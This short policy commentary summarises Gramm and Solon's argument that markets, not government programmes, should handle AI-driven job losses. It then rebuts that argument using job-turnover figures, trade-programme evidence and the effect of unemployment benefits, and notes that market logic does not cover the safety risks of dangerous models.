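In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* (2026), former Republican senator Phil Gramm and Michael Solon would leave adjustment to markets. They point out that about 5.1 million Americans have left or lost a job in an average month since 2000, while employers have filled more than 5.2 million new ones. On those figures, 8 million AI job losses in a year would add only about 13 percent to the number of people who leave or lose jobs in a normal year. They also argue that the trade programme failed and that each extra week of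 unemployment benefits keeps people out of work for up to a day longer. The recovery of 1946 gives them some support, since most veterans found work without the Employment Service.

But many of those 5.1 million people quit for better jobs, which is different from losing an occupation. Hyman's studies also showed that the evidence against the trade programme is weaker than Gramm and Solon suggest. Even if Gramm and Solon's estimate of the effect of benefits is right, 13 extra weeks of support would lengthen unemployment by less than two weeks. Their argument works only while employers keep creating jobs that people can do better or more cheaply than AI. It also doesn't apply to safety, where a company that releases a dangerous model may bear only a small part of the harm.
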